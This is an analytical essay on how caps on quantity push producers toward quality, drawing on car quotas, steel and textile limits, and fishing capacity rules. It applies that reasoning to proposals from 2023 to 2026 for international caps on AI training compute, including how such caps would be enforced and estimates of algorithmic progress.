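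By the 1970s scholars were studying the qualitative arms race as a subject in its own right. The Harvard physicist Harvey Brooks published *The Military Innovation System and the Qualitative Arms Race* (1975) in *Daedalus*. *Qualitative Constraints on Conventional Armaments* (Gessert and Cover, 1976), a study for the American arms control agency, listed the usual explanations for such races. Countries can afford only so many soldiers and weapons, technology seems to improve weapons almost without limit, and superior weapons have obvious advantages in battle. None of these explanations involves a treaty. Because budgets already limit numbers, some shift towards quality would happen without one.

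Around the same time, the strategist Colin Gray complained in *The Urge to Compete* that arms controllers had never studied arms competitions rigorously. Economists have had better data, because governments often cap the number of ordinary products whose prices and features are on record.

### Japanese cars under an export limit

On 1 May 1981 Japan announced limits on its car exports to the United States, under pressure from an American industry that had laid off almost 200,000 workers. The limit was 1.68 million cars for the year from April 1981. With separate allowances for utility vehicles and Puerto Rico, the total came to 1,832,500. Japan's trade ministry gave each manufacturer a fixed share. The cap was binding, since American imports of these vehicles had reached about 2 million in the previous year and had been growing by 14 per cent a year.

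The limit applied to the number of cars, not their value, so economists expected Japan to send better ones. Feenstra (1984), in *Voluntary Export Restraint in U.S. Autos, 1980-81*, explains why using Rodney Falvey's 1979 theory. Suppose a plain car costs $5,000 to make and a luxury car $10,000, and competition keeps prices equal to costs. A 20 per cent tariff raises the prices to $6,000 and $12,000, so the luxury car still costs twice as much as the plain one. Under a quota, every car, plain or luxury, needs one export permit. Exporters therefore shift permits between the models until both earn the same profit, say $1,000 a car. The prices are now $6,000 and $11,000, so the luxury car costs only 1.83 times as much. More buyers choose it, which raises average quality even though neither model has improved.

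In a second theory, by Carlos Rodriguez, manufacturers can change the car they make. Buyers want the services that cars provide, and total services equal the number of cars times the quality of each. In this model too, a quota raises quality and a percentage tariff does not.

Feenstra collected the prices and features of 22 Japanese car models and used a regression to estimate how price varied with length, weight, horsepower, fuel economy, gears and air-conditioning. He measured each car's quality as the price its features predicted. He did the same for 44 American models. The table gives his results for 1980 to 1981 as differences in logarithms, which are close to percentage changes.

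| | Number of cars | Average price | Quality per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese imports | −3.3 | +19.8 | +6.0 |
| American small cars | −9.3 | +11.4 | +0.7 |
| American large cars | −12.3 | +16.8 | +4.7 |

Feenstra used small American cars to estimate what would have happened without the restraint. Prices of Japanese cars rose by 8.4 points more than prices of small American cars, and their quality rose by 5.3 points more. He concluded that about two-thirds of the price rise due to the restraint reflected better cars, and the other third was a higher price for the same quality.

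Sales rose most for three of the most expensive models. The Toyota Cressida became heavier and more powerful, and the Datsun 810 Maxima gained air-conditioning and an automatic transmission as standard. Sales of the Toyota Celica Supra, which had more horsepower and a fifth gear, rose sharply a year later. Manufacturers already knew how to make all of these improvements, so this is evidence that a quota changes what firms choose to sell, but weak evidence on whether it speeds up invention.

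The two-thirds figure also depends on which American cars are used for comparison. Compared with large American cars, Japanese cars rose only 1.3 points more in quality and 3.0 points more in price, so quality accounts for a little over two-fifths of the extra price increase. Large cars are probably a worse comparison than small ones, because part of their rise in quality came from buyers moving to the very largest models. But small American cars competed directly with Japanese ones, so the restraint may have affected them too.

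The timing also complicates the evidence, because Feenstra used list prices from March or April and Japan announced the restraint in May. Manufacturers had probably settled the features of their 1981 cars before they knew its terms. They did have reason to expect some restriction, because the car workers' union had asked for protection in June 1980 and a bill to impose quotas had reached the Senate in February 1981.

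The later *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos* (Feenstra 1988) is more convincing because it covers 1979 to 1985 and has a better comparison. Japanese cars were under the quota from 1981, while small Japanese trucks faced a 25 per cent tariff from August 1980. Feenstra found substantial upgrading in the cars and no clear change in the trucks. Both theories predict this difference, and it is hard to explain by a general Japanese move to better vehicles.

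Feenstra estimated that without the restraint Americans would have bought 220,000 to 277,000 more of the Japanese cars in his sample in 1984, depending on how strongly buyers respond to price. The restraint therefore cut the number of cars by 11 to 14 per cent, but the total services they provided by only about 6 to 8.5 per cent. Upgrading offset roughly two-fifths to a half of the cut in numbers, assuming, as Feenstra did, that quality would have stayed at its 1980 level without the restraint.

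The upgrading may have been worth even less than that. *Measuring the Welfare Effect of Quality Change*, a later paper on the same quota, argues that the added features were worth less to buyers than such features had been before. Someone who wanted a cheap small car but had to take one with air-conditioning did not get the full benefit of the air-conditioning.

A cap on weight had a similar effect on steel. From 1969 to 1974, Japan and the European Community limited the tonnage of steel they sold to the United States. In *Quality Upgrading and Its Welfare Cost in U.S. Steel Imports 1969-74*, Boorstein and Feenstra split the change in price per ton into a pure price change, a change in suppliers and a change in the mix of products. The quality of the mix rose by 7.4 per cent over the period, again through a shift towards more valuable products that already existed. Economists also found signs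 that the quality of Chinese textiles sold to the United States fell after quotas on them ended in 2005, so the effect seems to work in reverse too.

### When a quota lowers quality

In theory, a quota can also lower quality. Herguera, Kujal and Petrakis, in *Quantity restrictions and endogeneous quality choice*, model a market with one foreign and one domestic firm, in which each takes the other into account when choosing its quality. If the quota is at, or just below, the amount the foreign firm would sell under free trade, both firms lower their quality. Average quality rises only when the quota is much tighter. Quality probably falls under the looser quota because firms improve their products partly to take sales from each other, and limiting one firm's sales leaves fewer to take.

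A quota at the free-trade level is equivalent to a freeze in arms control. This mildest form of cap may affect quality in the opposite direction from a severe one. But a freeze on missiles wouldn't necessarily make them worse, since governments don't build missiles to maximise profit.

*Tariffs vs. Quotas with Endogenous Quality* analyses a foreign monopolist and finds that whether a quota raises or lowers quality depends on who the buyers are. A monopolist who sells one model at one price has to set that price for the least eager customer, so it chooses the product's quality to suit that customer's taste. Under a quota, the monopolist sells only to more eager customers. Quality rises if they are eager because they are rich and like comfort, but it may fall if they are eager because they badly need a car of any kind.

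### Fishing boats that catch more every year

Many governments protect fish stocks by limiting the number of boats or the days they may spend at sea. An owner who cannot license a second boat can still fit the first with a bigger engine, better nets and more electronics. Economists call this "capital stuffing", and fisheries scientists call the resulting rise in catching power "technological creep".

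Deng Palomares and colleagues at the University of British Columbia reviewed more than 50 studies and found that boats' fishing power rose by an average of 2 per cent a year, due to equipment such as satellite positioning and echo-sounders. At that rate a fleet's fishing power doubles in 35 years, so a manager who wanted to hold fishing pressure steady would have to halve the number of boats, or their days at sea, in that time.

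*A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* gives a higher worldwide average of 3.5 per cent a year, with 1.4 per cent for industrial fleets and 5 per cent for small-scale ones. Its researchers estimated the rise in catch per unit of effort that changes in the amount of fish could not explain. Ho and colleagues measured algorithmic progress in AI in much the same way.

The database measures nominal effort by multiplying engine power, days at sea and the share of boats in use. If a government limited effort measured this way, boat owners couldn't get around the limit by installing bigger engines, but they could still add fish-finders. If it limited only the number of boats, owners could use either method to catch more fish.

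Creep can cancel much of what a limit achieves. *How technical change has boosted fish aggregation device productivity*, a study of the French tuna fleet in the Indian Ocean, warns that modernised vessels can undermine programmes to reduce fishing capacity. The fleet catches tuna around floating objects, many of them rafts that crews set adrift because fish gather beneath them. Its effort grew because crews set their nets around these objects more often.

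However, the yearly figures are averages over fleets under all kinds of rules, or none. Owners want to catch more fish whether or not a government limits their boats, so these figures are closer to a background rate of improvement than to the effect of a cap. The faster creep in small-scale fleets, which governments tend to regulate more loosely, is no evidence that limits are the main cause. To measure capital stuffing, a researcher would have to compare similar fleets with and without a limit, as Feenstra did with cars and trucks.

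### A small model of quality under a cap

A simple model illustrates why a cap might raise quality in one case and leave it unchanged or lower it in another. The model is not an estimate for any real industry or weapon.

A party has *n* units of quality *q*, so its total capability is *nq*, which is worth *V*(*nq*) to it. More capability is always better, but each addition is worth less than the last, so *V* is increasing and concave. A binding cap sets *n*, and the party chooses *q*.

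Suppose it pays for quality in every unit, as a carmaker does when it fits a bigger engine. A unit of quality *q* costs *c*(*q*), and improvements become steadily more expensive. The party maximises *V*(*nq*) − *n* × *c*(*q*), and its best choice satisfies

*V*′(*nq*) = *c*′(*q*)

The party raises quality, *q*, until the value of a little more capability equals its cost. If a cap cuts the number of units, *n*, the party has less capability, so a little more is worth more to it and it chooses a higher *q*. This holds for any concave value function *V*. For example, if *V* = 100 ln(*nq*) and the cost per unit is *c*(*q*) = *q*²/2, then 100/(*nq*) = *q*, which gives *q* = 10/√*n*. Cutting the number of units from four to one then raises the chosen quality from 5 to 10 and lowers total capability from 20 to 10.

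Research is different because the party pays for it once and can use the result in every unit. If research costs *R*(*q*), the party maximises *V*(*nq*) − *R*(*q*), and its best choice satisfies

*n* × *V*′(*nq*) = *R*′(*q*)

A cut in *n* now has two effects on the left side. *V*′ rises, as before, because the party has less capability. But *n* itself is smaller, because a discovery improves fewer units. The larger effect depends on the elasticity of marginal value,

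*ε* = −*nqV*″/*V*′

*ε* is roughly the percentage by which the value of extra capability rises when total capability falls by 1 per cent. A cut in *n* raises *q* only if *ε* is greater than 1. If *ε* is less than 1, the party does less research than it would without the cap.

When value is logarithmic, *ε* is 1 and the two effects cancel. For example, if *V* = 100 ln(*nq*) and *R*(*q*) = *q*²/2, the party chooses *q* = 10 for any *n*. Cutting it from four units to one leaves its research spending at 50 but lowers its total, *nq*, from 40 to 10.

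The next table shows what happens when a cap halves the number of units. Costs rise with the square of quality throughout.

| Value of total capability *Q* | *ε* | Change in quality, paid for in each unit | Change in total | Change in quality, bought once | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √*Q* | 0.5 | +26% | −37% | −21% | −60% |
| ln *Q* | 1 | +41% | −29% | none | −50% |
| a constant minus 1/*Q* | 2 | +59% | −21% | +26% | −37% |

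Total capability falls in every row, even where quality rises most. The size of *ε* depends on what the party wants capability for. A company whose revenue grows almost in proportion to its output has an *ε* near zero, so a cap reduces its return on research. A country that needs a certain number of surviving warheads, and has little use for more, has a high *ε* near that number.

An AI laboratory needs to develop a training method only once and can then use it in every later run. The logarithmic case also resembles the equation of Ho and colleagues, in which measured capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute. If a developer's reward were proportional to that measure, a cap on training compute would not change its research effort. This assumes the cap does not also make research harder by restricting compute for experiments.

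### Scarcity and the direction of research

Economists have long asked the same question about labour. John Hicks's theory of induced innovation, set out in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), holds that when one input becomes more expensive relative to the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Critics replied that a firm wants to cut its total costs and doesn't care which input the saving comes from. Daron Acemoglu's work on "directed technical change", from around 2000, supports Hicks under certain conditions. Scarcity raises the price of an input, so a method that gets more out of each unit is worth more, but there are fewer units to use it on. The first effect is larger only if other inputs are poor substitutes, so that halving the supply of the scarce one more than doubles its relative price. This is the condition *ε* > 1 again. Even then, research may change direction without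 speeding up. In 2010 Acemoglu showed that scarce labour encourages innovation overall if new technology makes an extra worker less valuable, as machines that replace workers do, and discourages it if new technology makes an extra worker more valuable.

### Matching a rival

A party that has to match a rival's fixed total has no such choice. If the rival's total is 40, a party with four units needs each to have a quality of 10. If a cap cuts it to two units, it needs a quality of 20 to compensate in full. At the research costs used above, this raises its spending from 50 to 200, which it must be able to afford. Japan's naval planners were in a similar position in 1922. They had 60 per cent of American strength in capital ships instead of the 70 they wanted, so they needed each ship to be about 17 per cent better.

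But the rival's total stays fixed only if the cap doesn't apply to the rival. Suppose both sides have four units of quality 10 and agree to keep two each. Both totals fall from 40 to 20, and each side still matches the other without improving anything. Either side could gain an advantage by improving its units, but that was also true before the agreement. The pressure to compensate in full is therefore strongest when a cap is one-sided or sets unequal limits, or when the task stays the same size after both sides have cut. For example, a missile force that must be able to destroy fifty cities still has fifty targets when the other side gives up half its launchers.

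## Proposals to cap training compute, 2023 to 2026

Arms-control negotiators counted missile silos because satellites could photograph them. People who want to limit AI have mostly chosen to count training operations, because a developer can estimate the number before a run begins and the chips that perform them come from very few factories.

An advance estimate matters because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, write that they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but that a test can reveal a dangerous ability only once a model has it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) add in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*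 that testers can miss dangers they haven't thought of.

The supply of chips is unusually concentrated. As Koopmanschap and Barten explain in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. With so few suppliers, inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre.

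### Reporting thresholds in law

Governments have so far used operation counts to require reporting rather than to limit training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must then notify the European Commission. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A California law passed later that year uses the same figure to define a frontier model.

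The proposed caps would ban training above a set amount of compute. Some set the limit at a tenth of the European reporting threshold and a hundredth of the American one, so they would ban many models too small to require reporting under either set of rules.

### Ceilings that come down

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called for a compute cap in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which *Time* published in March 2023. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of AI chips and limit the compute anyone could use to train a model. The essay gives no starting figure for the limit, but governments would lower it over the following years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms. Governments and militaries would get no exemption. Yudkowsky might have exempted systems trained only on problems in biology, but he would have dropped that exemption at once if it complicated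 the negotiations.

Later in 2023, Andrea Miotti, who then worked at the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group Control AI, proposed a numerical cap. Miotti's draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, sets a "moratorium threshold" of 10^24 FLOP and a "danger threshold" of 10^21. Developers between the two would have to follow safety rules. The parties would review the thresholds at least once a year, because better algorithms, and even improved prompting of a finished model, would reduce the compute needed for a dangerous system.

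This cap would have been binding from the first day. The companion paper *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) describes 10^24 FLOP as around the size of ChatGPT. Outside estimates of the training compute for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, were about twenty times higher. Since the treaty also prohibits possessing and using models above the threshold, it would have outlawed a product that already had many users.

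Miotti also proposed letting a single international laboratory, with scientists from all the signatory countries, train models above the cap once it had good evidence that it could do so safely. Yudkowsky had ruled out this exception. Miotti's plan would allow more capable successors but remove the rivals who might rush to build them. Governments would have to trust the shared laboratory more than they trust one another.

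The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a much higher limit in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which he revised in 2025. The limit starts at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times Miotti's figure, but it covers more computation, including the operations used to prepare data, train the model and run it. If another model generated some of the training data, that model's operations count too, so a developer could not get around the cap by using a huge model to teach a small one.

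Aguirre's second limit would prohibit any model from computing its output at more than 10^20 operations per second, roughly the combined speed of 100,000 H100s. Together, the limits would restrict inference as well as training, but not how many separate models or copies a company can run.

Al Ramiah and colleagues focus on how to enforce and update a cap. They discuss chips that count their own operations and stop at a limit, and chips that need a new licence after a certain amount of work. Tamper-proof versions would take years to develop. They suggest updating the threshold by giving models a broad set of capability tests. When a new model matches an older one's score with less compute, regulators would lower the threshold, leaving a wide margin for error because the tests are imprecise.

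This method measures the rise in capability per unit of compute instead of assuming a rate, but it works only after someone has built the more efficient model, so the cap is always slightly out of date.

The table below adapts Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of the thresholds in four proposals. Their figures for Miotti come from *A Narrow Path*, a plan he and others published in 2025, not from the 2023 treaty. They also list 10^25 FLOP as a prohibition proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, but that paper mentions the number only as an example from other proposals, in which crossing it would bring closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the later table may reflect what he meant in the earlier paper.

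| Proposal | Prohibited above | Duties or approval above | Limit on speed or chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, 2023 | a falling ceiling, no figure | – | shut down large clusters |
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | – |
| *Keep the Future Human*, 2023, revised 2025 | 10^27 FLOP, including inference | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s, with reporting above 10^18 |
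| *A Narrow Path*, 2025, according to Koopmanschap and Barten | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s, with licences above 10^17 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | no figure of their own | 10^25 FLOP as an example | 10^20 FLOP/s as an example |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025 | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | more than 16 H100s only in declared facilities |

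Better methods could close the thousandfold gap between 10^24 and 10^27 in a little over six years if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as the MIRI paper assumes.

### The MIRI draft

MIRI designed its proposed agreement to last for decades if necessary, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. The United States and China would lead it, and each could veto the decisions of its technical body.

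The authors call their numbers best guesses. They chose 10^24 FLOP partly because it is slightly below the compute used to train near-frontier models as of August 2025, such as China's DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24. By then developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. The authors left a margin because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs, and because they expected methods to improve before any agreement took effect.

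Proposals to cap training compute cite the Washington Treaty as a precedent for a limit below existing levels, since it made the naval powers scrap dozens of capital ships. They also cite the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, a less encouraging example because weapons laboratories could develop larger warheads without testing above the limit.

The draft sets a separate limit for existing models. Anyone can download many of these, so a treaty could not realistically stop people from using them, but it could stop people from substantially improving them. The draft therefore prohibits more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on any model that predates the agreement. Without this rule, a developer could add 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning to a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and stay within the main cap.

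A training run using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval. The developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the data centre, would each have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

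The definition of the unit matters, as it did with standard displacement for warships. Chips can calculate with numbers of different precision, and less precise operations are faster. The draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is larger, so a developer gains no allowance by switching format. An 8-bit operation counts as a full operation, although it is worth only half a 16-bit one, and a 32-bit operation counts as roughly two.

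The draft would also require every cluster faster than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Companies could keep their chips, but inspectors would monitor what they used them for. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were being used for, the owner would have to switch them off.

Sixteen H100s can perform 10^22 operations in about a week and would need about two years for 10^24. A person with a small private cluster could therefore reach the monitored range unnoticed, but a prohibited run would be impractically slow.

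The head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both accepted it. Either country could therefore block a lasting reduction in the cap by refusing to agree.

### Why the draft restricts research

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think a cap on compute would eventually fail unless governments also restricted research into better algorithms. Their argument assumes only that algorithms would keep improving under a cap, not that the cap would speed up the search for better ones.

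Suppose a certain capability takes *C*₀ operations today and the requirement falls threefold a year, the historical rate they cite. After *t* years it takes

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × 3^(−*t*)

A model that needed 10^24 operations at the start would need about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years and 1.2 × 10^22 after four. A little later it would need only 10^22, which a cluster that nobody has to declare could perform in a week. A regulator could lower the cap to match, but would then have to monitor ever smaller clusters. After three years, the equivalent of today's 16-chip limit would be less than one H100. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor consumer computers. That may be impossible, and the authors consider it morally undesirable in any case.

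Progress can also come in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Regulators could plan for a steady threefold decline each year, but a jump might make the threshold obsolete before they noticed. An approach to AI not based on today's neural networks might need far less compute from the outset.

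The proposal defines AI broadly and lets the technical body add new fields to the restrictions, on the grounds that prohibiting only machine learning might encourage researchers to develop other kinds of AI.

Article VIII restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose models, including methods that greatly reduce the compute they need. It also covers research into training a model across many scattered computers, designing better AI chips, and finding better ways to make them. More efficient chips would make a data centre easier to hide because it would use less electricity. The technical body would sort this research into "controlled" work, which governments would monitor, and "prohibited" work, which nobody could fund, teach, publish or host. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal.

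The draft resembles SALT II, which limited both the number of launchers and the number of warheads each could carry. It also resembles Forsberg's freeze, in which each prohibition covered a gap left by the others. But the missiles SALT II covered had to be flown before their owner could rely on them, and the other side could watch the flights. A researcher can work out a better training method on a whiteboard, without a physical test that others could observe.

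### How governments would check

If inspectors find a method in a developer's training code that isn't on the list of approved techniques, somebody has probably done restricted research. This check covers only declared runs, so the MIRI proposal also calls for monitoring people.

They think the number of people involved is manageable. The contributors credited on six major models add up to about 2,700, and they estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad.

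Parts of these proposals have precedents. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private laboratory. From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. Paying AI researchers who lose their jobs under an agreement to do other work may similarly be better than punishing them.

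But controls become harder to manage as they cover more people. The draft puts attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000 and the number of people with basic technical knowledge of AI in the millions. It concedes that a few researchers working on a different kind of AI, with ordinary computers, would be hard to detect. Nuclear secrecy also had an advantage that AI lacks, because a country with a stolen bomb design still had to make plutonium or enrich uranium.

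Under the MIRI draft, any party could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, but every member of the agreement's council would have to consent. The United States and China would be the first members, so each could block inspections of its own territory. They would therefore have to rely heavily on their own intelligence services to watch each other. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

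### How the option erodes

A cap becomes harder to enforce the longer governments wait. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping misuse of monitored chips, bringing new chips under control, and finding hidden chips. They expect inspectors to manage the first two even as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, because inspectors already know about those chips, but the search for hidden chips is likely to fail first.

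Satellites can reliably detect a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, mainly by its cooling equipment. The smaller a data centre is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building. Public records help, but researchers at Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify many of the rest, but about a million would still be unaccounted for.

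Ten thousand H100s at full speed perform 10^24 operations in a little more than a day. The MIRI draft therefore prohibits training runs that could be done in facilities much smaller than those satellites can reliably find, and the draft acknowledges that its 16-chip limit would be difficult to enforce. Aguirre's limit of 10^27 would be far easier to enforce. At a given state of the art, a lower cap is safer but harder to verify. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10,000-chip figure rests on a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

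Waiting also makes the rules less adequate. A cap on training does not restrict existing models, so if one were dangerous to run, governments would have to control inference as well. They would also have to do so if a model could do AI research, because it could help find the more efficient methods that Article VIII is meant to prevent. In August 2025 MIRI researchers judged that existing models were not obviously good enough at research for this to matter much, but that judgement becomes harder to defend with each new generation of models.

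### Is compute the right thing to count?

Sara Hooker, then a research leader at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small recent models often outperform much larger older ones. Developers can also get more capability from post-training and inference, which the usual compute count largely leaves out.

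*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes compute as an imperfect measure but the best available first filter, because regulators can estimate it early and cheaply and check it from outside. The paper recommends examining the models it flags more closely, and argues that compute alone should not determine what precautions a developer must take.

These are good arguments for a reporting threshold but weaker ones for a cap, which would stop a harmless model altogether.

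The small and large models Hooker compares come from different years and were trained with different methods. When the method stays the same, more compute generally produces a better model. Her objection is therefore a strong one against a fixed cap alone, but a weaker one against a cap combined with effective restrictions on research. If those restrictions failed, the number of operations used in training would become a steadily worse guide to what a model could do.

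The MIRI draft does less to control specialised models. A model trained only on genetic data might help someone design a pathogen even if it was trained with far less compute than a chatbot. For this reason, Biden's order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. The MIRI draft's general cap of 10^24 operations would allow such a model, although inspectors would have to approve it if its training took more than 10^22 operations.

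### What a cap would cost

The MIRI paper accepts that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argues that the ban is narrow and that governments already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons. But general and specialised work are hard to separate. A better way to train a medical model may also work for a general one, so officials would have to judge many ordinary research projects by what else they might lead to.

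A government could also misuse lists of researchers and chips for political control. The authors acknowledge this danger but consider it smaller than the danger of continuing without an agreement, which could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This comparison persuades only those who expect superintelligence fairly soon, because anyone who doubts that would be accepting permanent surveillance to prevent an event they consider unlikely.

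The biggest loss under a cap would be the benefits of models that nobody could build. Miotti argued in 2023 that most AI development used far less than 10^24 FLOP and would continue as before. That is still true of small specialised systems, but a 10^24 limit would rule out training a successor to any leading general-purpose model. The MIRI proposal would let people keep using existing models and would allow larger runs for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. It would give up the other benefits of larger models, and the American lead in AI, on the grounds that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable.

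Under the MIRI draft, people would keep using the models that existed when it took effect, with any faults their developers had not corrected. Developers could repair many of these faults within the draft's allowance of 10^23 FLOP for further training, but not those that only a new model could fix. Supporters of the nuclear freeze faced a smaller version of this problem, since a ban on new warheads also blocked safer ones.

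## How fast capability per unit of compute rises without a cap

The MIRI draft assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates of up to sixtyfold. Suppose a capability now takes a hundred times the compute that a cap allows. Developers could reach it legally after about four years at the lower rate, or a little more than one year at the higher rate. These estimates come from years when no treaty limited training, so they indicate roughly how fast compute needs would fall if a cap had no effect on research.

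### Working backwards from published models

The cleanest way to measure progress would be to train models with each year's methods on the same amount of compute and compare them. Researchers have done this only with small models, because a frontier training run costs too much to repeat with outdated methods. They mostly work from existing models. For each one they need a release date, a test score and an estimate of its training compute, which companies often keep secret.

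One way to measure how fast capability per unit of compute rises is to pick a score, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and plot their compute against their release dates. The slope of a line through those points gives the yearly reduction in compute needed to reach that score. Another way is to fit an equation that relates compute, date and performance. This can use more of the data, but it gives a wrong answer if the assumed relationship is wrong.

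The answer also depends on the performance target, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains for image recognition. An old design could have reached an easy target with somewhat more compute, so better methods seem to matter little. But it might have needed an unrealistic amount of compute to reach a hard one, so better methods appear to account for almost all of the progress.

### From threefold to sixtyfold

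The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who analysed about 230 models released between 2012 and 2023. They began with an equation for pretraining loss:

*L = A / N^α + B / D^β*

*N* is the number of weights in the network, *D* is the amount of training text, and the other letters on the right are constants. The paper represents better methods by replacing *N* and *D* with "effective" amounts that grow by a fixed percentage each year even if the real amounts don't change. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so growth in either effective amount raises effective compute. The paper found that better methods doubled effective compute about every eight months, which is a little less than a threefold increase each year.

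Their estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out gains from reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning. It also describes a period when larger training runs mattered more than better methods. By their extrapolation, better methods improved models from 2014 to 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while actual compute grew about a millionfold.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the sixfold figure. Ho and colleagues placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, and because the tests measure finished models, the result includes some of the gains from post-training. In three families of Meta's Llama models, the return to compute, *k*, averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, the quality of the algorithms, *b*, rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

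*e*^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is *k*, which is estimated from only twelve models. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives about fourfold progress a year, while using the Llama 3.1 family alone gives about twentyfold. Compute seems to have added less capability in the Llama 3.1 family, so the equation attributes more of the gain to methods. The full range of estimates is from no progress to fiftyfold a year.

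In the same data, frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held constant, better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year. So a cap that stopped all growth in training compute would have left developers with a little over half their usual progress, provided it did not also slow their research. Given the uncertainty in *k*, the share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine-tenths.

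*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest figures. Scher, who also worked on the MIRI draft, fitted trend lines to models from 2023 to 2025, using an index that averages ten tests. On the median line, the compute needed to reach a given score fell sixteenfold each year. On a weighted average of the lines, it fell nearly sixtyfold. To check this, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. The newer model was better and had taken about a tenth of the compute, a fall of roughly fortyfold a year.

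Lines fitted to so few points can give absurd results. One of Scher's showed a 30,000-fold yearly improvement, and another only twofold. A commenter on the post suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, had driven the result. Scher reran the analysis without them, and the average fell only to 44-fold while the median stayed at sixteenfold. The commenter withdrew that objection but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to the tests. Newer models also do more reasoning at inference, so some of the apparent saving is compute shifted from training to use. After weighing other evidence, Scher estimates a yearly improvement of about twentyfold.

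Epoch AI's 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these studies and estimates growth of about tenfold a year. It reports that the 2024 study's statistical method could be badly off because it assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. One critic says the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute per year | Range |
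|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | pretraining compute for a given loss, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | training compute for a given capability, among frontier models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | all training compute, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |
| Scher, 2025 | least compute for a capability someone has already reached | 16× or 60×; own view 20× | 2–200× |

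The range for the 2024 study comes from a later recalculation with updated data, which Epoch AI reports.

### Catching up and breaking new ground

Scher measures "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly developers learn to reproduce a known capability with less compute. This can be faster than progress at the frontier because once one company has built a model, its rivals know the capability is possible and may learn how the company did it. They can also train a smaller model on that model's output, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capability using about 3 per cent as much training compute, not counting the compute used to train the original.

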